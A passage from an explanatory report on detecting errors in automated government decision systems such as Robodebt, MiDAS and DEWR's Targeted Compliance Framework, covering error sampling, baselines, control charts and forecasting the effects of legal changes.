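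The share of cases without a debt held steady at 20 per cent, which should also have been questioned. The manual process had investigated the most suspicious 20,000 of about 300,000 discrepancies a year, while the new system was designed to cover them all. Less suspicious cases should produce fewer debts, so the share without a debt should have risen. HMRC was similarly reassured by a steady match rate, even though its search window had grown from one year to five.

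### Sampling errors against a fixed ceiling

A ceiling on the error rate needs no baseline. Unlike the fixed ceilings on refusals described earlier as halt triggers, it requires reviewers to check a random sample of files and count the wrong decisions. For example, an agency that tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent might have reviewers check 100 files a month and halt the system if they find ten or more errors.

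| True error rate | Errors expected in 100 files | Chance of a halt each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 5 | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 55% |
| 20% | 20 | 99.8% |

Checking ten files would have been enough to detect a problem as severe as the one in MiDAS. When 85 per cent of findings are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least five wrong findings. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, the software skipped the same legal step in every third-penalty cancellation, so a reviewer needed to check only one of those files to find the error.

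Review detects a constant error only if the reviewer recognises it. A reviewer who followed DEWR's guidance would have approved all 964 cancellations. In Michigan, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives halfway results for cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A reviewer in 2013 might have considered those findings correct. Glenn examined Robodebt's business rules and was satisfied that its debts were accurate on the information available to the department, although the scheme was unlawful.

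Reviewers therefore need to start from the legislation, and some of them should be lawyers from outside the agency. The Ombudsman's guidance advises agencies to test automated systems from the legislative rules upwards each time they modify the system. Agencies should also run these tests when the law changes, because the existing advice would not have prompted a test in 2022, when Parliament changed the law but DEWR did not change the software. The government's explanation of the 2022 bill describes a good test case, in which a person misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. The old law made cancellation compulsory if the person had no reasonable excuse, but the new law required an official to make a choice, and the software gave officials no way to make one.

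### Carrying the old baseline across a launch

When an agency replaces a system, it can keep the old baseline until it has checked the new decisions. This works best for measures that the new system isn't supposed to change. If a government plans to investigate 40 times as many people, the number of debts will be of little use for detecting errors, but the share of debts reduced on review should stay roughly the same.

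The evidence behind each decision is another useful measure, and it doesn't depend on people complaining. Before Robodebt, the department could use its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, it left people to find the records themselves. A chart of the share of debts supported by fortnightly pay records would probably have shown a sharp fall in the first weeks. Managers could have said the fall was intended, but they would then have had to defend raising debts without the records.

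A baseline taken from the old system can't reveal a mistake that the new software has copied from it. Such a baseline would not have helped with the 964 cancellations, because the old practice was itself the error.

### Forecasting the effect of a legal change

Before a new law takes effect, an agency could write down which rate it expects to change, in which direction and by roughly how much. If the rate then stays the same, the agency would treat that as an alarm. This check is an inference from the Australian case, and the Ombudsman's report doesn't recommend it.

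An analyst can test whether a new law has changed decisions as expected by moving the centre line of an ordinary control chart to the forecast rate on the day the law takes effect. Suppose an amendment is expected to lower the refusal rate from 10 to 9 per cent at an agency that makes 1,000 decisions a week. If the rate stayed at 10 per cent, a CUSUM with a baseline of 9 per cent and a bad rate of 10 per cent would take about nine weeks to signal.

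For the Targeted Compliance Framework, a better measure to forecast than the total number of cancellations was the share of third failures without a reasonable excuse that ended in cancellation. The old law required this share to be 100 per cent, whereas under the new law officials should sometimes have decided against cancelling. The total was the wrong measure because the new programme in July 2022 changed it for other reasons.

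If officials would have spared one person in 20, the chance of 59 cancellations in a row without an exception is below 5 per cent. At 36 cancellations a month, DEWR would have reached 59 in less than two months. If officials would have spared only one in 100, the chance falls below 5 per cent after 299 cancellations, which would have taken a little over eight months. Even if they would have spared only one in 200, the chance of 964 cancellations without an exception is below 1 per cent.

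This check can miss an error that the forecast shares. DEWR in effect forecast that the amendment would change nothing, and an unbroken run of cancellations would have matched that forecast. Someone outside the team that drafted the law should therefore write the forecast, and they should have to give a reason for predicting no effect when the legal wording changes from "must" to "may".

DEWR could try this when third-penalty cancellations resume. It should not show the forecast to the officials who make the decisions, because they might treat it as a quota and spare one person in 20 whatever the circumstances.
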